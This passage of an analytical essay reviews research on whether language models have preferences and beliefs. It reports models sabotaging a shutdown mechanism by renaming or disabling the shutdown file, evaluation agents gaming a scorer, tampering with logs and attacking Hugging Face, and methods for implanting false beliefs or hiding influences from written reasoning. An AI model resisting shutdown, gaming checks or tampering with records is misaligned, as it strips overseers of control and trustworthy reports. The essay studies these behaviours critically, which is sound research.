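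where N is the number of people saved, and calculated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for one in another. It would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

The logarithm makes these exchange rates very sensitive to a and b. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is e raised to the power of the gap in b divided by a. With a gap of 1, the exchange rate is 2.7 lives when a is 1 and 12 when a is 0.4. A small a means that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices. A ratio of ten to one may therefore reflect a modest preference for Japan combined with little sensitivity to numbers. That would still be a bad trait in a system that allocates medical aid, but it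 is different from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". An interpretationist can treat the coherence of the models' preferences as a large part of what it takes to have desires. But this coherence is weak evidence that the models aren't just imitating human writers. Almost everyone would rather see poverty fall than receive a kayak, and human writing contains countless comparisons of this kind. A model that imitated a sensible writer should also avoid cyclic preferences, and a larger model should imitate such a writer better. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because the models learned from much the same text.

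### When the format changes the answer

If a model has a preference, its answer shouldn't depend on how we number the options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between different countries' average human answers (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

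They also had models compare job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to give its reasons before its rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling it that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, though people in all three roles should recognise a good letter.

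Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such effects too, and found few. GPT-4o ranked the outcomes in much the same way in seven languages, with typing errors, under different labels, and with long software logs placed before the question. Models did sometimes choose "A" whichever option it stood for, but Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt forbids saying so. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but in both orders it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. A model that merely favoured the letter "A" would not have changed its answers to suit the sum. Mazeika and colleagues counted both orders, which makes the $3,000 case a 50-50 split.

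Khan and colleagues then returned to how GPT-4o values lives in 11 countries, this time testing the effect of letting it express no preference. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

Khan and colleagues read the neutral answers as equal valuation, and suggest that the earlier hierarchy came from the forced choice. I think this goes a little too far, because developers train models to avoid favouring one nationality, so GPT-4o might give the neutral answer even if it has a preference. The four-point test also used both orders, so a preference for the first position can't explain the hierarchy. But the result undermines the claim that the hierarchy is deeply ingrained, because a preference that disappears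 whenever the model has a third option will influence few of its decisions. A better test would offer the neutral option and unequal numbers, such as one person in Japan against five in the United States, since a model that values lives equally should choose the five.

### Adding a cost

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by what they do when something is at stake. Nothing happens to a model when it answers "A" to a multiple-choice question, so researchers in several studies have tried to give its choices consequences.

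In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had models play for points. They told the models that going for the most points would bring pain, or that giving up points would bring pleasure, and they varied the stated intensity of the feeling. In at least one trade-off each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly maximised points until the intensity passed a threshold, then mostly chose to avoid the pain or gain the pleasure. Llama 3.1 405B was somewhat sensitive to intensity but didn't switch as clearly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain and tended to choose points over pleasure at every intensity.

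A fixed rule such as "always avoid pain" could explain what Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but it couldn't explain a switch at a threshold, which requires a model to weigh the points against the pain in some way. But the pain was only described in a prompt, and someone choosing for a fictional character would weigh it similarly. So the experiment is much better evidence that models can make such comparisons than that they feel pain.

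*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), by Tagliabue and Dung, compared the preferences models reported with the choices they made as they moved through a virtual environment, and found that the two were generally robustly correlated. In a second experiment, altering the questions generally changed the models' answers, although the answers stayed consistent in some narrower ways. The correlations in the first experiment make it less likely that the preferences come from the format of one questionnaire. However, they would also appear if a model played the same character when answering questions and when moving through the environment.

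In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models do the work they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a short version of a job and a version with twice as much work. Three kinds of job were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative jobs required the same length of output, models were usually more likely to choose the short version of the tedious ones. This gap was larger in more capable models.

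In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the 200 questions came from the website Quora, but Wang and colleagues wrote 20 to match what models produce when told to write whatever they like, which is mostly contemplative essays about things like memory and attention. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every other category, and a model's favourite category would typically beat its least favourite 97 percent of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question about one time in seven.

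More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, in line with *Utility Engineering*. In a third experiment, with tasks from various occupations, the evidence for this trend was weak once Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured the option in the first or second position. They also mention that parallel work by Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

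It isn't obvious that a model gives anything up by doing the task it chose. A person who picks the longer list of temperatures loses part of an afternoon, while a model produces more tokens, and the experiment is supposed to find out whether it minds. The choices are still more informative than bare answers, because they show what the model will do when someone lets it decide. Wang and colleagues argue that developers had no reason to train for a dislike of tedium, since customers want machines to do tedious work. That makes deliberate training an unlikely explanation, but models could have picked up the dislike from human writing, which is full of complaints about dull jobs. Wang and colleagues couldn't check whether the dislike was already there after pretraining, because they had no access to models that had only been through that stage.

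### Do preferred outcomes motivate?

We normally expect people to work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of seven models. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scales predicted 94 percent of the choices not used to fit them, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported isn't limited to the models of 2024.

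Next, the researchers asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. A panel of three other models then compared the two pieces without knowing which version of the prompt each came from.

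Across 8,400 comparisons, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Large differences in utility had no more effect than small ones. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

The models could have done better, since their work won 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised its win rate to 61.2 percent. When winning would fund something generally harmful, the win rate fell to 40.5 percent against work done for a competition with no stated cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals.

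The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and so seen no point in trying harder, even if the fitted utilities do describe what they want. The competition was fictional, and many models can recognise a test. But disbelief alone doesn't explain why a harmful prize made a difference. Harmful prizes may well work differently, for instance because training has taught the models to hold back whenever certain topics come up. In that case, the models' effort responds to cues in the prompt, and the experiment gives no sign that it responds to the fitted utilities.

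Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives, at least in these tasks. They didn't test the most capable models because of the cost. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but the results for task performance were mixed or null. So the utilities may be real dispositions to choose and recommend, without the wider influence on behaviour that a human desire normally has. Such dispositions would fall well short of desires on the view that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about.

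### Models that resist being shut down

A desire to survive would be more worrying than a dislike of a task such as alphabetising. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on working.

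The sabotage fits a desire to go on existing, but it also fits a desire to finish the problems, which a model can't do if its machine is off. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to tell these desires apart by changing the prompt. They mainly used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version of the prompt 1,000 times.

In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's setup, the model had to collect several problems and submit all the answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. With no earlier mention of a shutdown, it made that request straight away in only 7 percent of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything else as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit its answers early or save its work, so the other 93 percent of runs did not necessarily involve sabotage. When the first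 message warned the model that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, compliance rose to 84 percent. In some of the remaining runs, the model tried to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run.

Whenever the model failed to comply with the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore told it that allowing the shutdown took precedence over every other instruction. They also told it to keep making requests, because it had sometimes stopped altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. With these instructions, the model complied 100 percent of the time.

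| What the model learned | Expected if it wants to finish the task | Expected if it wants to survive | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next request causes a shutdown | Resistance | Resistance | 7% |
| It must comply with any shutdown | Some resistance | Some resistance | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over everything else | Compliance | Some resistance | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace it | Compliance | More resistance | 100% |
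| Shutdown comes only after it submits its answers | Compliance | Resistance | 100% |

The first two versions can't distinguish between the explanations. The precedence instruction does better, but an obedient model that also wanted to survive might comply with it, so the last two rows matter most. In one, the model learned that it would be wiped and replaced, which should matter to a model that wants to survive but makes no difference to the maths. In the other, Rajamanoharan and Nanda went back to the original instructions and moved the shutdown to the end of the task. A model that cared only about the task would then have no reason to resist, while one that wanted to survive would have as much reason as before. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

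If a model never resists in 1,000 runs, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of resistance in that situation is below about 0.3 percent. Even a weak desire to survive would almost certainly have shown up if it prevailed in one run in a hundred, but a desire that always gives way to instructions would not. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, and say only that the environment provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They also point out that the model may never have thought it was in danger. In 89 percent of the runs where it disobeyed the warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

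Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, it reduced resistance less than their own wording did. Palisade also reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, than in the user's message. Neither explanation predicts this. The two teams partly agree, though, since Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete tasks.

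In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one critic argued that the task explanation is not reassuring, because people have long worried that an AI system would avoid shutdown as a means to some other goal. Almost any goal is harder to achieve once the system is switched off, so it need not value its own existence to avoid shutdown. One of the researchers replied that it matters a great deal whether the goal comes from the instructions or stays with the model across conversations. If it comes from the instructions, developers can add a rule that shutdown takes priority, and the experiment suggests that current models will follow it.

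I think both are right about different questions. The experiment is evidence against a standing desire to survive, but it is also evidence that models will sometimes protect their ability to finish a job. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly separates the claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will do so where the result would be catastrophic. It adds that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

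### The comparison with ape language

In the 1970s, researchers tried to find out whether chimpanzees and other primates could master human language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, is in danger of repeating their mistakes. According to the paper, the ape researchers read human traits into other agents, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models itself.

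The warning about attributing human traits to AI applies well to shutdown experiments. A program that disables its own off switch gives little evidence that it "didn't want to die", though that explanation comes to mind at once, and researchers had to change the prompt to show this. The complaint about anecdotes fits some of this research, but not Palisade's, which ran more than 100,000 trials. Those trials alone didn't settle what the models wanted, because researchers also needed a theory to work out which prompt changes would distinguish between the possible desires.

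People who study scheming can reasonably reply that a single transcript can prove a model is able to disable a shutdown script, and that a developer needs to know this whatever the model's motive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also treat the original observation as a legitimate concern, because an agent that misreads its instructions can do damage. Anecdotes become a problem when someone uses them to show how common a behaviour is or what the model wanted.

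### The motive behind an attack

Someone investigating an incident must start from what the agents left behind. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill, when a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

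Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to find the answers. The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has succeeded. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, describes behaviour that fits this judgement. Within four hours, the agents found a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that only wanted answers to copy would have had much less reason to do this.

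The investigators could also read the agents' messages and chains of thought, which provide more direct evidence of a motive than actions alone. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they used AI systems to help. In a post archived by The Code, one investigator says the team had no strong reason to think these systems would sabotage the work. The investigator also claims "some understanding" of the events and a pretty good overall picture of how the agents reasoned about certain topics, including whether they knew that people would object to what they were doing. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they couldn't assume every record was genuine.

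The agents presumably wanted to understand the scorer as a means to something else. They may have wanted a high score, or they may have thought that beating the scorer was the task, much as Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was the real puzzle. OpenAI could test these explanations by clearly telling similar agents that only honest solutions count. Agents that had misunderstood the task should then stop studying the scorer, while agents that wanted a high score should continue if they expected not to be caught.

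## Testing for beliefs through answers and actions

Some experiments on desire depended on what the models believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have resisted a shutdown because it thought the warning was part of the puzzle, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have thought their task was to beat the scorer. The simplest way to find out what a system believes is to ask it. If the coding agent says the test is faulty, the programmer could take its word for it, as she would with a colleague.

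An agent could say that a test is faulty without believing it. If the user has been grumbling about the test, the agent may just be agreeing with her. It may also be playing an engineer who has found a bug, or repeating a comment in the file that calls the test wrong. She can check these explanations by saying in a fresh session that she trusts the test, giving the agent a different role, or deleting the comment. If the agent still says the test is faulty, its answer probably depends on the test itself. But an agent can rely on a claim in everything it does without believing it.

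### Belief and acceptance

An engineer designing a bridge may assume that every lorry will weigh twice as much as she expects. She uses this figure in all her calculations but would never bet on it. Philosophers say that she accepts the claim, meaning that she treats it as settled for a certain purpose, without believing it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the possibility that language models accept claims without believing them, and doubt that current methods of searching a model's activations for beliefs could distinguish acceptance from belief.

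One recommendation for telling belief from acceptance is to observe behaviour in many different situations. A belief stays much the same from one context to another and changes with the evidence, whereas what someone accepts depends on what is practically at stake. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to assume that a test is correct, and the test expects a function to return 3. Later in the same session, she asks the agent which tests a colleague should double-check. If the agent believes the test is correct, it should leave that test off the list, but if it only accepted this for the task, it may well include it. She could also show the agent a proof that the function should return 2. An agent that believed the test was correct should now doubt it, while one that had only accepted it as instructed could carry on treating 3 as the right answer.

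Changing the stakes is a less reliable way to distinguish belief from mere acceptance than it looks, because an agent can change its behaviour without changing its belief. Suppose the agent is 95 percent confident that a test is sound, and checking the test would cost $1. If relying on a faulty test would cost $10, the expected cost of not checking is $0.50, so the agent should skip the check. If it would cost $100, the expected cost is $5, so the agent should check. To show that the agent merely accepts that the test is sound, the programmer would have to find that its confidence changes when only the stakes do.

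Friedman and Duede also mention the view that beliefs are fragmented, so people can believe different things in different contexts. On that view, an agent that treated the test as correct while coding and as faulty while reviewing might have believed what it acted on in each case. How it responds to evidence would then be a better guide to its beliefs than whether its answers stay the same.

### Measuring confidence

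Evaluators can estimate a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer, or looking up the probability it assigns to the word "yes". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine all three methods, using the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* as an example.

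A common check on such figures is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the claims to which it gives 80 percent confidence are true. Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It says it is 90 percent confident in ten of its answers, and seven are right. It says it is 60 percent confident in the other ten, and six are right. We group the answers by stated confidence and take a weighted average of the gaps:

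calibration error = Σ (n(k)/N) × |share correct(k) − stated confidence(k)|,

where n(k) is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Here the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.1.

A low error doesn't show that the figures express beliefs. If the model had said 65 percent every time, its error would have been zero, because it got 13 out of 20 questions right. Keeling and Street also quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who say that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. A high error doesn't show that the figures misreport what the model believes either, since people are often sincerely overconfident. Calibration compares stated confidence with the facts, but we want to compare stated confidence with the model's credence.

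Keeling and Street object to relying on a single stated percentage because the model draws each reply at random, so the figure depends partly on chance. Asking the question many times reduces much of this problem. If nearly all of a hundred replies fall between 93 and 97 percent, the model is clearly disposed to answer about 95. It's harder to know why, since it may be imitating the figures people usually give for such questions.

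Evaluators can also estimate a model's confidence by asking a question many times and counting the answers, without asking the model for a percentage. If it names Fincher in 95 runs out of 100, they infer that it is about 95 percent confident. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer about 40 percent confidence. But the user can change these counts by changing the sampling settings, even though the model stays the same. If "yes" has a probability of 0.75 and "no" a probability of 0.25 at a temperature of 1, "yes" rises to 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.63 at a temperature of 2. Many programs also discard unlikely words before drawing one. At a temperature of 1, a program that kept only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to more than 0.7 would answer "yes" every time.

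Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, with no words discarded, is the least arbitrary choice, because those settings reproduce the probabilities that the model learned in training. They add that even with these settings, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should match the model's credences. The two could differ. A quiz contestant who is 40 percent confident in Fincher, 35 percent in Coppola and 25 percent in Tarantino will say "Fincher" every time, since that is her best guess. If a model did the same, we would wrongly conclude that it was certain.

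Evaluators who use the probabilities of individual words need a rule for turning them into a credence. Suppose that when someone asks whether Fincher directed the film, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, "sure" 0.05, "no" 0.15, "probably" 0.12 and everything else 0.13. If only "yes" counts, the model's credence is 0.55. If we add "sure", which means the same, it is 0.60. If we also ignore every word that neither affirms nor denies the claim, it is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last one ignores "probably", which expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12 percent chance of saying "probably" with a 55 percent chance of saying "yes". Models also give different probabilities when the question begins "Is it true that", even though its meaning is the same.

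Keeling and Street conclude that language models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the figures evaluators report could be generally wrong even if the credences exist. This conclusion assumes that a credence is an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. On the behaviourist view, which is common in economics, credences are instead whatever numbers best represent an agent's choices. Keeling and Street set this view aside because evaluators don't base their claims on consistent choices.

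A programmer who prefers the behaviourist view could offer the agent a ticket that pays one point if the test is faulty, and raise the price until the agent stops buying. If the agent pays up to 0.8 points, we can provisionally put its credence that the test is faulty at 0.8. Like Ramsey's method, this assumes that the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the test is faulty. The price is most useful alongside other measures. If the agent's price, its stated confidence and the share of runs in which it calls the test faulty all fall after it reads the specification, a change in belief is a simple explanation for all three.

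### Coherence and consequences

A model's credences, if it has any, should be consistent. Its credences in a claim and in the claim's negation should add up to 1, and if one claim implies another, the model should be at least as confident in the second as in the first. An agent that pays $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if a test is faulty, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the test is sound, spends $1.20 for a certain return of $1. One violation would prove little, but if a model's answers regularly broke these rules, or changed with every rewording, no single number could describe its confidence in a claim.

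A model might also pass these tests by having learned each answer separately. It is more revealing to change one answer and see whether others follow. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of training a model to say that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025, which might make it more confident that publishers will update astronomy textbooks in 2026. The probability calculus tells us how much more confident:

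P(update) = P(update | planet) × P(planet) + P(update | no planet) × P(no planet).

Suppose the model thinks an update has a probability of 0.8 if there is a new planet and 0.1 if there isn't. If its credence in the planet rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its credence in the update should rise from 0.17 to 0.73. If it announces the planet confidently but still gives the update a probability of 0.17, it has probably learned to repeat a sentence without drawing any conclusions from it.

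### Implanting a false fact

It's hard to trace a belief that a model picked up in ordinary training, because its training data are so large. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made this easier by choosing false claims and trying to make models believe them. They knew which claims they had added and could compare each altered model with the original.

They used 24 claims. Some contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others are technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest are about events just before or after the end of the model's training data. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting details and likely consequences.

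The researchers then tried three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions and kept the one that worked best. For mechanistic editing, they altered the weights directly to replace one association with another, such as changing the right temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

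Someone who believes a claim uses it even when nobody has mentioned it. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues gave the models practical jobs, such as writing the code for a smart oven, and asked about direct consequences, such as safety rules for bakery kitchens. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they get. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers left out unclear responses.

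Prompting and document training both passed these tests on most claims, while mechanistic editing largely failed. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, models trained on the inverse cube law changed their estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Document training also worked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

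When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single text, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tests of whether it had connected the claim with the rest of what it knew. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would have missed the difference.

For events after the end of the training data, agreement with the false version is weak evidence that the training had implanted it. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the original model also often favoured the false version, in which nothing had happened. When asked directly about these events, the original model declined to answer about half the time, compared with 20 percent for the trained one.

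### Beliefs under challenge

The prompted models did well as long as nobody questioned the claim. Slocum and colleagues then challenged all the models in three ways. They told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked the models to find the error in a text that stated the false claim. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

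Under this pressure, the prompted models often abandoned the claim. They seem to have accepted it for the task, in Friedman and Duede's sense, without believing it. The models trained on documents mostly kept the claim, and often tried to convince Claude that Claude was wrong. The main exceptions involved claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

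The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning hardly changed the model's belief in the claims, and it switched sides partway through no more than 10 percent of the time in any group of claims. This could mean that the beliefs were firm, or just that nobody had trained the model to question its assumptions.

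These tests would be of little use if a model that was only pretending could pass them. Slocum and colleagues checked this by telling a model to pretend that the claims were true. It did well on direct questions but badly when they told it to scrutinise its answers. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. By contrast, when they labelled each training document as false, the model still adopted all but the least plausible claims. The tests can therefore detect at least one kind of pretence, though a model that pretends better might still pass.

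These tests conflict somewhat with Friedman and Duede's criteria. Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence, whereas Slocum and colleagues treat a claim's survival through four rounds of good arguments as a sign that the model believes it. The important comparison is between how easily the model gives up this belief and how easily it gives up its others. Someone who has read 40,000 documents that say to bake cakes at 450°F shouldn't change their mind because one stranger disagrees. But if the model stuck to 450°F after reading a trusted thermometer and watching several cakes burn, it would be holding on to the claim more firmly than people usually hold beliefs about baking. A fuller test would offer evidence of different strengths and compare the model's response with its response to evidence against things it learned in ordinary training.

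The experimenters know which documents they used, but they have to infer that the training produced a belief from the model's behaviour and from separate tests on its activations. The method does give them control over the cause. The original model puts cakes in at 350°F and the trained one puts them in at 450°F, so the difference must come from the training. The only open question is what kind of state the training produced.

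*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports weaker effects. Training a model on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its sentiment on closely related questions, but not its behaviour on loosely related questions or practical tasks. Training on politically slanted conversations did affect a practical task.

One explanation is that the documents about factory farming never produced a real belief. Another is that the model had the belief but no desire to avoid cruelty. A request for a cake recipe gives the model a goal for which oven temperatures matter, but a belief that factory farms are cruel wouldn't affect its choices unless it also had that desire. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling the model to choose the least cruel supplier and checking whether it then used the information in the documents.

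### Beliefs supplied in a prompt

Document training needs a new model for every set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe whatever fact they put in a labelled part of its prompt. They wrote about ten thousand false facts and 200 to 500 documents for each. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the documents, placing the matching fact before each one. Afterwards they gave it facts it had never seen.

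A response counted as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and didn't mention the prompt as its source. The original model passed on 9 percent of simple questions. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on a hundred facts and 86 percent after training on ten thousand. These rates are for new facts from the same generator as the training facts, and they were lower for facts from two public datasets. When a user challenged it, the trained model was also more likely to back down than models trained on a single fact.

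Requiring the model not to mention the prompt sensibly excludes responses such as "the provided facts say that cakes bake at 450°F", which suggest that the model is only following instructions. But it may also exclude some beliefs, since people often mention that they read something in a newspaper and still believe it. We could learn more by asking the model to rely on the claim for a new purpose, or by asking whether the source is right.

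Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for relying on the fact without naming the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but they point out that it also made those scores weaker evidence of belief, because the reward may teach a model to pass the tests without believing the fact. They tried to limit this problem by testing the model on different kinds of questions from those they had rewarded.

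Their study also suggests a rival explanation for some of the success of document training. Training on false documents may make a model readier to treat anything as real. They compared how likely models were to say that 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, were real. Models trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart, while the model trained on many facts in prompts kept most of it. A model's assertion of the implanted claim may therefore partly reflect this general change, as well as a belief about that particular subject.

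### Self-reports and written reasoning

We could also ask a model how it came to believe something, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Its explanation and its written reasoning are still behaviour, and Friedman and Duede note that models' accounts of their own actions are often misleading.

Researchers can check some of these accounts by implanting facts. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. After a basic version of document training, some models named the implanted claim. They named it about as often when the researchers said the information was true, because the training had made the topic more likely to come up. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and naming the claim is almost no evidence that the model regarded it as false.

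When the researchers mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and put a special marker before each invented document, the models almost entirely lost the ability to name the claim in a single reply, although they still asserted it when asked about the subject. Both a four-turn conversation with another model and a question about whether they had any surprising beliefs helped them identify it. Slocum and colleagues think the question worked because the invented documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. If so, a model can correctly report its own beliefs because of an accident in the wording of its training data.

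Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. One way to test this is to add something to the prompt, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Sutradhar and Roger in effect ran this test with their new facts. These were false and absent from the training documents, so a model that relied on one had almost certainly got it from the prompt. When the original model relied on a new fact, its response nearly always included the fact's source. After the model was trained on ten thousand facts, 86 percent of its responses to simple questions relied on the new fact without mentioning the prompt in the reasoning or the answer.

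They had set out to produce this result, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary models leave out what influenced them. It does show that training can stop a model from mentioning an influence without removing the influence. If the coding agent doesn't mention in its reasoning a comment in the file that the test is wrong, the programmer can't conclude that the comment had no effect. She would have to delete the comment and see whether the agent still edits the test.

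A remark in an agent's written reasoning can be much stronger evidence than the absence of that remark. In an invented example, agents taking a shortcut write that they just need a pass in 30 percent of runs, while agents making a repair write this in 1 percent. The remark then favours the shortcut by 30 to 1. Its absence favours the repair by only 1.4 to 1, because most agents taking a shortcut wouldn't have written it either.

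## What a look inside the system adds

When the programmer deletes a comment and the agent stops editing the test, she learns that the comment affected the agent's behaviour, but not how the agent interpreted it. With the model's weights, she could also examine the activations the network computes between reading the comment and editing the test. Some researchers hope to find a model's beliefs in those activations.

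### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's input from the model's activations. Friedman and Duede describe how a researcher might train one to detect truth. She gives the model the sentence "China is bigger than the Vatican" and records the activations at one layer, a stage of the network's computation. She labels these activations "true", labels those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" "false", and does the same for many more sentences. She then trains the probe on the activations and labels, without showing it the sentences.

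A simple probe calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about which sentences are true, and w is a candidate for a "truth direction".

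The model might never use this information. To find out, the researcher can steer the model by adding a direction v to its activations partway through the computation:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. She can also remove a direction, which researchers call ablation, or exchange one direction for another. If v plays the role she thinks it does, the output should change in a way that makes sense. Chalmers describes such a test on the model that learned Othello from lists of moves. Researchers altered its activations so that a probe would read a black tile on one square as white, and the model then made moves that suited a white tile.

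A change in a model's output doesn't always indicate a new belief. When researchers amplified a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge, but it hadn't necessarily come to believe anything new about it.

### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an inner representation is like a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

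Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. The requirement reflects the idea that a model's beliefs should help explain its success, which false beliefs would rarely do. An alternative is to require only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on lies could reasonably believe them, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet.

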